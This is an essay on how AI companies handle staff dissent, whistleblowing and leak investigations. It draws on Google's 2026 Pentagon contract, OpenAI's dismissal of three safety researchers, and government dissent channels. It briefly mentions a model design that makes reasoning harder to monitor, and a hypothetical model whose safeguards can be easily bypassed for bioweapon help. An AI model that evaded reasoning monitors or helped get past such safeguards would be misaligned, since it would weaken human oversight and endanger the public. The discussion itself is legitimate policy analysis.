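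Google has a public code of conduct but keeps its more detailed policies internal. In a survey for Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), it said these policies cover credible safety concerns even where nobody has broken a specific policy, and that investigators can examine senior management without asking permission. Asked about staff who go to regulators, journalists or civil-society groups when internal channels fail, Google claimed to protect them fully. Companies evidently describe their protections too favourably in such surveys. A year later, Google's British staff were disputing contracts that forbade them to criticise the company. OpenAI also claimed full protection, but its explanatory note mentioned only government agencies.

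None of these companies regularly publishes how many reports it receives or what happens to them. AIWI's *AI Companies* contrasts this with a study of 70 Dutch companies, 54 percent of which published whistleblowing statistics. AIWI also interviewed current and former AI company insiders and found that many did not know about or understand their employer's system. One former insider said managers would automatically find out if somebody took the training on internal whistleblowing. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using the official channels. AIWI exists to help whistleblowers, so it probably hears more from worried staff than from contented ones.

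When AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their policies, one of them sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. The article does not name the company.

AIWI warns that 95 percent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. That figure would be high even if internal reporting were no riskier than any other kind, because most people start there. But an employer can only retaliate against someone it knows has reported, and it often learns this from an internal report.

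### What report numbers can show

The best-known evidence that companies benefit from a busy reporting channel comes from the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch. In a 2020 study, they analysed a hotline provider's records of nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer government fines and material lawsuits, and paid smaller amounts. In an earlier summary for *Harvard Business Review*, Welch and Stubben estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the system was associated with 6.9 percent fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4 percent less in settlements over three years.

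The number of reports depends on how much goes wrong in a company and how willing its staff are to mention it. Companies with more reports had fewer lawsuits, which suggests that the amount of wrongdoing doesn't explain most of the differences between companies. A busy hotline is therefore probably a good sign, and managers may be wrong to be proud of a silent one.

But this correlation does not prove that the reports prevented any lawsuits. Competent managers may both encourage staff to speak up and break fewer laws, in which case their companies would have fewer legal problems even if nobody read the reports. All the companies in the sample had a hotline, so Stubben and Welch's study doesn't compare having one with having none, and it didn't count leaks. The study is also a poor guide to the concerns most common among safety staff, because a company that lawfully trains a model it cannot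 control may face no fine or lawsuit until the harm is done.

### Two government channels for disagreement

Governments have much longer experience with staff who object to lawful decisions. The US State Department's Dissent Channel lets diplomats send disagreements over foreign policy straight to the Secretary of State. It arose partly from a leak in November 1970, when a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia, signed by more than 50 Foreign Service officers, reached the press while they were still collecting signatures. Berndt and Holzer, in *The State Department Dissent Channel*, recount that President Nixon telephoned a senior official in the middle of the night to demand that he fire the officers. They kept their jobs, and three months later the department formally allowed officers to dissent. In its first instructions, in November 1971, the department emphasised that dissent should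 stay "in-house", at least to begin with.

The State Department's Policy Planning Staff manages the Dissent Channel. Under the rules described in the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017), the staff has two working days to acknowledge a message and 30 to 60 working days to send a substantive reply. The rules forbid reprisals, and the department's inspector general investigates interference.

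Diplomats sent an average of almost nine messages a year between 1972 and 2017, but the number varied widely. Maitra (2011) counted 75 in the four years of the Carter administration and 84 in the following 12 years under Reagan and Bush, a fall from about 19 a year to seven. Diplomats sent only one in 2008. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Dissent in the Foreign Service*, based on dozens of interviews during the Reagan years, reports that many officers were afraid to use the channel. The formal protection against reprisal was the same under Carter and Reagan, so officers were presumably responding to how they thought their superiors would react to dissent.

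Few dissent messages are known to have changed policy. In 1971 Archer Blood, the consul general in Dhaka, and his colleagues protested against American inaction over mass killings in East Pakistan, now Bangladesh. The Nixon administration kept its policy and reassigned Blood to Washington. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that later messages about Iraq, Syria or President Trump's first travel ban had shifted policy, although about 1,000 people signed the one about the travel ban. The one apparent success it cites is a 1992 message about Bosnia, which some have credited with helping to prompt the 1995 Dayton peace agreement. The messages about Bosnia, Syria and the travel ban all leaked.

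Berndt and Holzer are more positive, writing that messages often feed into policy reviews, change the timing of a decision or influence how leaders think about the problem years later. Holzer used to oversee the channel, and outsiders cannot check the claim because most of the messages are still classified. But the public record probably understates the messages' influence, because people whose message persuaded the Secretary would have had little reason to leak it.

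More recently, staff used the channel to object to the dismantling of USAID, the American foreign aid agency. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) credits their message with prompting inquiries in Congress, but the government still closed the agency.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants, has procedures better suited to technical disputes. An engineer who disagrees with a draft decision can refuse to concur and attach written reasons, and managers have to answer those reasons before they issue the decision. Once the agency has taken a position, the engineer can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel of people who were not involved in the decision reviews it, and the engineer can propose a member. A senior manager decides in writing, and the engineer can appeal. Staff typically file only a handful a year.

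The procedure has sometimes influenced decisions, but slowly. Joram Hopenfeld, an engineer at the agency, argued from 1991 that it was underestimating the danger of cracks in steam generator tubes. In 2001 an expert committee agreed that some of his points had merit and recommended more research, though it did not call for plants to close. Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, filed an opinion in 2013 asking for the plant to be shut until its owner could show that it would withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. Managers rejected his case, and he appealed. In August 2014, before the appeal was decided, the Associated Press obtained his paper and reported its contents. The agency rejected the appeal the next month. An independent panel and a right of appeal had not kept the dispute private, but the agency had detailed reasons ready when the public began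 to ask.

| Channel | Who reviews the objection | What the objector gets |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, misconduct | An investigator, usually from compliance, HR or security | Acknowledgement in two business days, update within 30 days |
| OpenAI, AI safety concern | The compliance team with subject experts | Notice that the review has ended |
| State Department Dissent Channel | Policy Planning Staff, for the Secretary of State | Substantive reply in 30 to 60 working days |
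| Nuclear Regulatory Commission, differing opinion | A panel not involved in the decision | Written decision and a right to appeal |

### Google and the Pentagon in 2018

These channels are mostly for individuals or small groups. In 2018 Google employees tried to change a decision collectively. The company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 employees signed a petition to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which began with the statement that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned.

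In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following March. It then published AI principles, promising not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. That October it dropped out of the competition for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because of the principles.

The employees had won, but the concession cost Google fairly little. Maven was reportedly worth only about $9 million to the company at first, with hopes of much more later, and Google completed the work it had already agreed to do.

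### The classified contract of 2026

Google removed the promises about weapons and surveillance from its principles in February 2025. A year later the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose, including on classified networks. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, spent about two months trying to stop Google from agreeing. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) is an unusually full account of internal dissent, though it gives only his side.

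Turner began by posting messages in a staff discussion channel, one of which drew more than 125 heart reactions. He understood that Google discouraged organising in large channels, so he wrote privately to the people who had reacted. Within a day or two, about 250 colleagues had signed a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, whom Turner considered the one person the company could not risk losing. Dean signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon's terms. Senior managers meanwhile assured Turner that Google would also refuse those terms.

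Turner took vacation days to write a 25-page counter-proposal. It included a seven-seat review body to advise on government contracts, with two seats for Google's cloud business. The body could delay a contract by at most ten days. Pichai could overrule it, but a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose when he did. On 1 April Turner sent the document in a direct message to Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to subordinates, who seemed enthusiastic but said he would hear nothing for months. The senior staff never answered him.

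On 27 April, more than 600 employees published a letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work. They argued that on classified networks their technology could be used for harm "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". Google signed the contract within hours, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Turner found out at 11:45 that night from a Signal group chat, because Google had not announced it internally. According to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), a DeepMind researcher said a week later that many colleagues still had not heard about the contract.

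The contract states that Google's AI "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that this wording does not bind the Pentagon. Google also has to adjust its models' safety filters if the government asks.

Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he left on 9 June and could not do any more work for Google once it had signed the deal. Sofia Liguori, the DeepMind engineer who resigned in October, had stopped working the day after the contract became public, using up sick leave and holiday. She also objected to Project Nimbus, under which Google supplies cloud and AI services to Israel. In a farewell letter quoted by Biddle, she urged her colleagues to "stay human" and told them she no longer believed their technology would do more good than harm.

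Dean left Google in August. In 2018 he had pledged not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Turner praised him for honouring the pledge but acknowledged that no public information linked his departure to the contract. He may have left for other reasons. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that news of Dean's departure came minutes after Hassabis had told staff he was stepping down as chief executive to become chairman.

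Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military. It could point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms. Hassabis has argued that AI companies need to work with governments so that democratic values prevail, and that Google still only takes on work whose benefits substantially outweigh its harms. Google's ethics review has apparently stopped it from bidding for at least one drone contract. One can also argue that an elected government, answerable to courts and a legislature, has a better claim than several hundred engineers to decide how a country defends itself.

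Turner answers that Google cannot weigh the harms of uses it cannot see. This is a strong reply for classified networks. It does not settle who should decide on military uses of AI, but the employees were asking their own employer to decline a contract, as suppliers often do, not claiming a veto over the Pentagon.

### Why the staff had less leverage

The 2026 protest was smaller than the one over Maven in 2018. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees in 2018, and roughly one in 20 signed the Maven petition. The letter of April 2026 eventually gathered around 1,000 signatures in a company of about 190,000, or one in 190. The share within DeepMind may have been much higher, but Pichai was answering for the whole company.

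Organising had also become harder. Laura Nolan (not the reporter), an engineer who resigned over Maven, said that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. She added that layoffs had weakened technology workers, and that companies now hope AI can replace some engineers. Google also kept quiet about the negotiations, so its staff had little to organise around until the decision was almost final.

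The largest change was probably in what might happen to a company that refused. After Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Google's leaders had just watched the government do this to a competitor. They also knew that refusing would not deprive the Pentagon of AI, because other suppliers had already agreed.

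Employees still had some influence. In March, *The New York Times* reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had backed out of Maven and its researchers had signed the brief supporting Anthropic. OpenAI's Pentagon contract led to staff protests, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation. Altman then called the deal "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. The OpenAI protesters had the advantage of public attention. Turner thought a few researchers whom Google could hardly replace would have more effect than a hundred ordinary resignations, but as far as outsiders know, none of them threatened to leave over the contract.

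The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that about 300 DeepMind staff in London were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because of Google's military work. British law can compel an employer to recognise a union that has enough support, but it then requires bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays. Recognition would give staff an organisation that Google could not shut down as it could a mailing list, but it would not give them a say in who Google's customers are.

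### Public dissent in September 2026

By the autumn of 2026, staff at other companies were objecting openly, mostly because of the dangers of AI itself. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, and OpenAI employees spoke publicly about their fears. 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Biddle describes a wave of researchers leaving because they feared that AI might one day turn against humanity.

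None of this required anyone to disclose a secret. A petition also offers some safety in numbers, because a company can dismiss one critic far more easily than 394. Like the 2024 open letter, though, it gives outsiders little evidence to check. The following month, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees over the handling of sensitive information, which is much riskier for staff than stating an opinion.

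### A right to refuse particular work

The Congressional Research Service notes that diplomats who can't accept a policy may ask for an assignment it does not affect, which gives them an option besides obeying or resigning. An AI company could similarly let its staff refuse work on military projects or on models they consider unsafe, without damage to their careers.

OpenAI already forbids retaliation against anyone for "refusing to participate in misconduct". That would protect an engineer who refused to falsify a test result, but not one who objected to a lawful Pentagon contract that the company had approved, because working on such a contract is not misconduct under the policy.

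Refusal can be effective when a project depends on particular people. Bloomberg reported in 2018 that nine Google engineers had declined to build a security feature the company needed to win sensitive government contracts, and that Google postponed it. But a right to refuse is much less useful when the product is a general-purpose model. The Maven engineers knew they were working for the Pentagon, whereas someone who makes Gemini, Google's main AI model, better at reasoning improves it for every customer, including the military. Liguori worked on electricity grids, so she had no military assignment to refuse, but she still resigned.

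Like resignations, refusals can remove the most careful people from the most dangerous work. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's non-concurrence procedure avoids this by letting an engineer stay on the job and refuse only to sign the decision. An AI company could copy it for release decisions. A safety researcher who declined to sign would have to give reasons, and the executive who went ahead would have to answer them in writing.

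### Fewer disclosures, or later ones?

An internal channel for objections might keep people from taking them outside the company even if it cannot change decisions. In the 2010 survey, only 16 percent of the federal employees who reported wrongdoing inside their agency also reported it outside. The survey does not show how many of the others were satisfied and how many had given up.

The minority who go outside have often raised their objections internally first. Peck's opinion reached the press after managers had rejected it. The two OpenAI employees' warning about model testing reached the newspapers after executives had set it aside. Turner tried for months to persuade Google before he published his criticism of it. Even then, he withheld most of his petition and the details of a private lunch with Dean. For people this determined, an ineffective channel seems mainly to postpone disclosure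 or public criticism. It can also strengthen their story, because they can show that the company knew.

A company may only need to delay its answer to staff objections until the decision is made. Google only had to keep its staff hoping until it signed the contract. I would not assume that companies design their channels to do this, but a review with no deadline has that effect anyway. It also carries a risk for the company, because staff who realise that a review was never going to affect the decision are less likely to use the channel next time.

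Many people will accept a decision they dislike if somebody has clearly considered their argument, and the federal employees worried more about being ignored than about being punished. The State Department must give its dissenters a substantive reply, and the nuclear regulator must give its engineers a written decision. OpenAI could promise the same for safety concerns, by a set date before the model's release. That would probably satisfy a researcher who thinks a test was inadequate, but probably not one who believes the company is about to cause a catastrophe, unless the person reading her report can delay the release.

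## Leak investigations and dismissals

When details of secret work appear in the press, the company usually tries to find out who supplied them. Investigators start with the people who had access, and anyone who had already objected internally is an obvious suspect. Such inquiries are part of what security specialists call an insider-risk programme, a standing effort to detect employees and contractors who misuse their access by spying, stealing, sabotaging systems or talking to reporters.

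### How an insider-risk programme works

The best-documented model is the US government's. In October 2011, after the army analyst Chelsea Manning had passed hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents to WikiLeaks, President Obama issued Executive Order 13587, which requires every agency that uses classified computer networks to run an insider-threat programme. Under minimum standards from November 2012, each agency must put a senior official in charge, train its staff to recognise warning signs and monitor what people do on classified networks. Analysts can combine the monitoring logs with personnel, security and counterintelligence files. Contractors that handle classified information have needed a programme since 2016, so an AI company with cleared staff must have at least a small one.

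Monitoring systems log who opens, copies, prints or sends a file, and on classified networks they can also capture keystrokes and screens. Software compares this activity with each person's usual pattern and raises an alert when, for example, an engineer downloads thousands of files the week before she resigns. News articles and tips from colleagues also prompt inquiries. If an analyst finds no innocent explanation, investigators preserve the main suspect's accounts, list everyone else who had access and begin interviews. They often interview the main suspect last so that they can recognise a false answer. The inquiry may end with no action, a warning, a loss of access, dismissal or a referral to the police.

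Logs are most useful for identifying a leaker when few people have seen the document. In 2017, journalists at The Intercept showed the US government a copy of a secret National Security Agency report. The agency found that six people had printed it. One of them, a contractor named Reality Winner, had also emailed The Intercept about a podcast. The FBI arrested her within days. When thousands of people can open the same file, as with much of the code in OpenAI's shared repository, the log leaves too many suspects, and investigators have to rely more on who talks to outsiders, which always includes safety staff who work with outside evaluators.

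Monitoring also fails when nobody acts on what it reveals. Colleagues of Jack Teixeira, an airman who posted classified documents in an online chat group, noticed several times that he was looking at intelligence he did not need. They did not tell the security officials who could have stopped him.

Executive Order 13587 forbids the programmes to try to deter or detect disclosures that whistleblower law protects. This limit is sensible but hard to apply, because a whistleblower's downloads can look just like a spy's. McClatchy reported in 2013 that some agencies told employees to watch their colleagues for signs of stress, and that a Pentagon document equated leaking with aiding the enemies of the United States. A private company's programme has no similar exemption for disclosures to outside evaluators unless the company writes one.

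AI companies say little about how their security teams work, presumably so that spies cannot plan around them. Their recruitment of former intelligence officers is public, but their rules for opening an inquiry mostly aren't. According to a February 2026 news report, OpenAI's security staff had used a special version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. They gave it a published article, and it searched internal documents, messages and emails for the same information and for the people who could have seen it.

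### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak studied whether people can supervise a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. He was also the technical contact for METR in the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Balesni, a founding member of the safety group Apollo Research, worked on the same inquiry and on commitments between companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

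The investigation reportedly began with a leak to The Information, which published an article on 1 September about Astra, a new OpenAI model with a design said to improve its performance while making its reasoning harder to see. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays an investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. During September, its security team reportedly called them into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. California generally bars employers from demanding access to personal accounts, but makes an exception for investigations of misconduct.

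Greenblatt worked at the time for Redwood Research, one of the two organisations that OpenAI had invited to examine the Hugging Face records. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the chats with him were set to delete messages after a chosen time. Investigators may see this as an attempt to destroy evidence, but people who work on security also use the setting routinely so that a stolen phone reveals less. Once the messages were deleted, OpenAI could not read them and the researchers could not use them to clear themselves.

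Korbak, Wang and Balesni explained their dismissals in posts on X and, at greater length, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter to OpenAI's safety committees.

| Employee | Ground for dismissal, as the employee reports it | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing |
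| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which implied that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared any; he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he sent |
| Wang | Opening an executive's email | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

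Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI told him the reason for his dismissal verbally and put nothing in writing, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

All these grounds come from the people OpenAI dismissed, and the company has been much vaguer. On 1 October it said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that the violations included work with an outside organisation that evaluates models. A week later OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond such work. It described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini without connecting it to METR. These statements leave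 it unclear whether Korbak's dealings with METR were a reason for his dismissal.

OpenAI has consistently denied punishing criticism. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". A research leader told staff in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

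Some evidence supports OpenAI's position. Korbak had written on X on 11 September that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni had posted that AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. Hundreds of their colleagues had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, and there are no reports that OpenAI dismissed anyone for signing. The company also had a real leak to investigate, and any company would worry about an employee reading an executive's email.

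But OpenAI's statements are hard to reconcile. It says the three broke "clear policies", yet it also agrees with the recommendations in their letter. One was that OpenAI should clearly set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would hardly be necessary if its policies on this were already clear.

By the end of October neither side had published documents that would settle the dispute. OpenAI had not released the rules it says the three broke, the findings of its investigation or a description of what they shared. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) cites a *Bloomberg* report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which may or may not mean the model designs in the *Journal*'s account. The researchers deny being the source for The Information's article, which they say undermined their own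 work. Their letter includes no messages from managers approving what they did, and it mentions a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say nobody at OpenAI ever raised with them.

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October with 11 sets of questions and asked for answers by 13 November. According to Constantin, they wanted to know what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. The letter does not compel OpenAI to answer. California's attorney general can demand documents and sent OpenAI a subpoena around the time of the dismissals, but his inquiry is about cybersecurity incidents and the risks of OpenAI's models.

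Critics noted that two days before the dismissals, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with an independent evaluator or auditor. In the opinion piece *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, written with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) argues that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for doing so. These actions are not necessarily inconsistent, because a company can open its records to an evaluator on agreed terms and still punish an employee who hands over something else. However, OpenAI has not said what the terms were.

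### Two earlier disputes at OpenAI

In April 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI had dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Aschenbrenner worked on a safety team. Izmailov worked on reasoning and had also spent time on a safety team. Much less is public about Izmailov's case.

In a podcast interview that June, Aschenbrenner said he had written a brainstorming document about safety and security and sent it to three outside researchers for comments about six months before his dismissal. He said that colleagues often did this and that he had first checked the document for sensitive material. When he asked OpenAI what was confidential in it, he said, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence, or human-level AI, by 2027 or 2028.

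In the meantime he had written a memo criticising OpenAI's protection against foreign spies and sent it to members of the board. He said the company gave him a formal warning for this and later told him that the memo was why it was dismissing him instead of warning him again. OpenAI said that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure. Its recent security overhaul suggests that his concern about spies was justified, but does not show whether he broke a rule.

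The third dispute did not involve a leak. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president in charge of product policy, for alleged sex discrimination against a male colleague. She had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT because she feared that it would harm users and that the company could not reliably keep it away from children. She called the discrimination allegation "absolutely false", and the company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Better rules on information would not have prevented this dispute, since managers can find other grounds for dismissing someone, honestly or not.

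### How ordinary work becomes an offence

An outside evaluator cannot investigate an incident without sensitive information. OpenAI gave METR and Redwood six days to examine the Hugging Face attack. Their technical contact had to answer questions about logs, models and internal systems as they came up, and decide what was within the investigation's scope. If lawyers had needed to approve every reply, the investigation might well have ended before they finished. Korbak and his colleagues write that the inquiry was unprecedented and that "internal policies were being developed in real time".

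Suppose a newspaper publishes a secret a few weeks later. Investigators look through hundreds of messages that the contact sent in a hurry, and some look careless. Messages that everyone treated as cooperation in August can look like a breach in September. Views of Aschenbrenner's document changed in a similar way over a longer period.

If a rule is so broad that most people break it, managers can also choose whom to punish. Even a manager acting in good faith may be more forgiving towards a colleague he trusts, and he probably has less trust in one who campaigns against his plans.

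Classified documents carry a mark showing their level, and the holder can look up who may receive them. This partly solves the problem of deciding what may be shared, and AI companies could use the same approach for outside evaluations. Before the work began, a written agreement would name the people on both sides and list the kinds of information they may exchange and those they may not, such as model weights or the designs of unreleased models. It would also name an executive to answer questions about unclear cases within a few hours. Staff would use a company channel that keeps a record, so that nobody has to reconstruct deleted chats.

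Under such an agreement, OpenAI could have checked Korbak's messages to METR against a list. Balesni's case is harder because he was negotiating with several companies and says board members and senior executives knew about his work. "Senior members of OpenAI were supportive" is a weak defence if the investigator asks who approved a particular document. A short written approval from a named executive would have either protected him or shown that he had exceeded it.

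Wang's problem was mainly technical. Access delegated for a recruiting task should expire automatically. A rule could also protect people who promptly report their own mistakes. American aviation has had such a rule since the 1970s. Regulators generally waive the penalty for a pilot's inadvertent violation if the pilot reports it within ten days to a system run by NASA. An AI company would have to exclude deliberate snooping, and its access logs should show how many emails someone opened.

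New rules should apply only from the day the company announces them, and a first mistake in good faith should normally lead to a warning. A company may reasonably object that it cannot list every secret in advance and must be able to immediately dismiss someone who is handing its designs to a competitor. It can keep immediate dismissal for deliberate or seriously harmful disclosures, and give its reasons in writing.

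Clear rules could still be bad ones. The rule "Share nothing without approval from the legal department," for example, would make a six-day investigation nearly useless and let the lawyers, whose job is to protect the company, decide what the evaluator sees.

### Deterrence and the chilling effect

Companies have a reason to dismiss leakers beyond punishing them, since colleagues may be less willing to leak when they see that investigators can identify a source and that the source loses a well-paid job. The same dismissal might also silence people who had no intention of leaking. Wang wrote that the message to everyone still at OpenAI was to expect the same if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. She is in dispute with the company and is describing a likely reaction, so her statement cannot show how many people reacted that way.

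There is very little direct evidence on how visible dismissals affect internal reporting and leaks. A good study would count internal reports and external leaks at many companies before and after a visible dismissal and compare them with similar companies that dismissed nobody. AI companies do not regularly publish counts of internal reports, and nobody can count undetected leaks. The earlier meta-analysis found no clear relation between threats of retaliation and actual reporting, but it covered reports of wrongdoing, mostly at workplaces where nobody had just been visibly dismissed.

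OpenAI's history offers at most weak evidence that dismissals discourage staff from speaking out. The "Right to Warn" letter appeared less than two months after the news of the 2024 dismissals, so the dismissals had not silenced everyone. But the signatories who still worked at OpenAI stayed anonymous, perhaps partly because they feared being dismissed or losing their equity. That August, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of advanced AI. He did not mention the dismissals, and attributed the effect to OpenAI being unready for what it was building and to the growing influence of its communications and lobbying staff.

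In 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* learned of the dismissals on the day they happened. The three say they were not the source. Later that month the paper obtained an account of the security team's interviews and the phone checks. Dismissing suspected leakers therefore did not keep OpenAI's internal affairs out of the press, though some of the coverage was about the dismissals themselves.

Governments have punished leakers much more harshly, with unclear results. The Obama administration prosecuted more people for leaking to the press than all its predecessors combined. Agencies referred an average of 39 suspected leaks a year to the Justice Department during Obama's presidency and about 104 a year in 2017 and 2018, according to figures published by Secrecy News. The increase suggests that any deterrent effect did not last into the Trump administration, but referrals also depend on how eager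 officials are to pursue leaks, and Trump's officials were very eager.

In a 2013 review of research on ordinary crime, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. If this also holds for leaks, a company with good access logs could respond to minor breaches with only a warning and lose little deterrence. It may not hold for people who act from conscience and expect to be caught, as some whistleblowers do.

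A dismissal under unclear rules probably discourages careful people more than determined leakers. Someone who plans to leak can avoid company systems and meet a reporter in person. A researcher who collaborates with METR leaves a trail of meetings and messages under her own name, and can reduce her risk only by saying less. She may also decide that a journalist who promises anonymity is safer to talk to than an evaluator her employer invited in. Punishing one person can also push another to go outside, at least by Edward Snowden's account. He has said that his decision to go to the press was influenced by the prosecution of Thomas Drake, who had raised concerns through official channels at the National Security Agency.

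The company can limit the damage by telling staff what the offence was. An explanation such as "They shared a design document with someone who had no agreement with us" frightens people who might do that, while "They broke our trust" could frighten anyone who speaks to outsiders. OpenAI may have had legal or privacy reasons for giving the vaguer explanation, but it could have described the prohibited conduct without naming anybody.

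### Telling retaliation from enforcement

Outsiders judging such a dismissal usually know that the employee was a critic and that the company alleges a breach. They would expect to see both facts whether the company was retaliating or enforcing its rules. The fact that all three employees had been outspoken about safety does not prove retaliation, and its weight as evidence depends on how common such outspokenness was among staff, which outsiders do not know.

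Suppose OpenAI chose three people at random from everyone who had broken its information rules. If one in ten of the rule-breakers had been outspoken about safety, the chance that all three would be outspoken is one in a thousand, and retaliation would look very likely. If six in ten had been outspoken, the chance is about 22 percent, and the pattern would be weak evidence of retaliation. The higher share is quite plausible, because most of the people who exchange information with safety evaluators work on safety. The three also knew one another and worked on related problems, so a single inquiry could easily reach all of them.

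A company's motives for a dismissal can also be mixed. The employee may really have broken a rule that the company would have overlooked in someone less troublesome. When US courts review the dismissal of a federal whistleblower, they consider the strength of the employer's evidence, the strength of its motive to retaliate, and how it treated people who did the same thing but weren't whistleblowers. Outsiders can often guess at the motive, but the evidence and the records of how other staff were treated are in the company's files. Even the dismissed employee rarely knows whether colleagues received a quiet warning for similar conduct.

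An official investigation can obtain those files, but it is slow. Wells Fargo dismissed a manager in 2010 after he reported suspected fraud to his superiors and an ethics hotline. Seven years later, the US Labor Department ordered the bank to reinstate him and pay about $5.4 million, though the bank disputed the findings. That is a long time for an AI safety researcher worried about the next model. The three at OpenAI may not have even this option. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer Nolan quotes, knows of no law that protects sharing information with a private safety organisation.

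A company that wants people to believe its account could let an independent lawyer, acceptable to both sides, read the investigation file and compare the case with how it treated other staff. The lawyer could then publish a finding on whether the company applied its rules consistently, without revealing any of the secrets involved.

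## What employees may lawfully disclose, and to whom

No law appears to have protected the three OpenAI researchers for sharing information with private safety organisations. If they had reported a serious danger to California's attorney general, a state law might have protected them. Protection depends on who makes the disclosure, what danger it concerns and who receives it, and the rules differ between San Francisco, New York and London.

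A disclosure can be lawful without being protected. An American engineer who publicly criticises her employer without revealing anything confidential usually commits no offence, but in most states the employer can still dismiss her for it.

### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws are meant for employees who catch their employer breaking the law. California's general statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, is typical. It protects any employee who reports what she reasonably believes to be a violation, either to a government agency or to someone in the company with authority to deal with it.

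The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a case that the statute misses. A safety tester finds that someone who makes a little effort to get around a model's safeguards can get extremely effective help with making a biological weapon. The company releases the model anyway, and the tester wants to warn the government. Unless the release broke some law, section 1102.5 would not stop the company from firing her for doing so.

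Congress has protected staff who raise safety concerns in aviation, nuclear power, mining and food production, but not in AI. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff tried to use securities law instead. In a 2024 complaint, the staff argued that the company had misled investors by failing to keep its public safety commitments. That argument would not help staff at a company that had made no such commitments. Forty-four states let employees sue over a dismissal that violates public policy, but courts have expected them to name a specific statute that the employer broke.

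### California's SB 53

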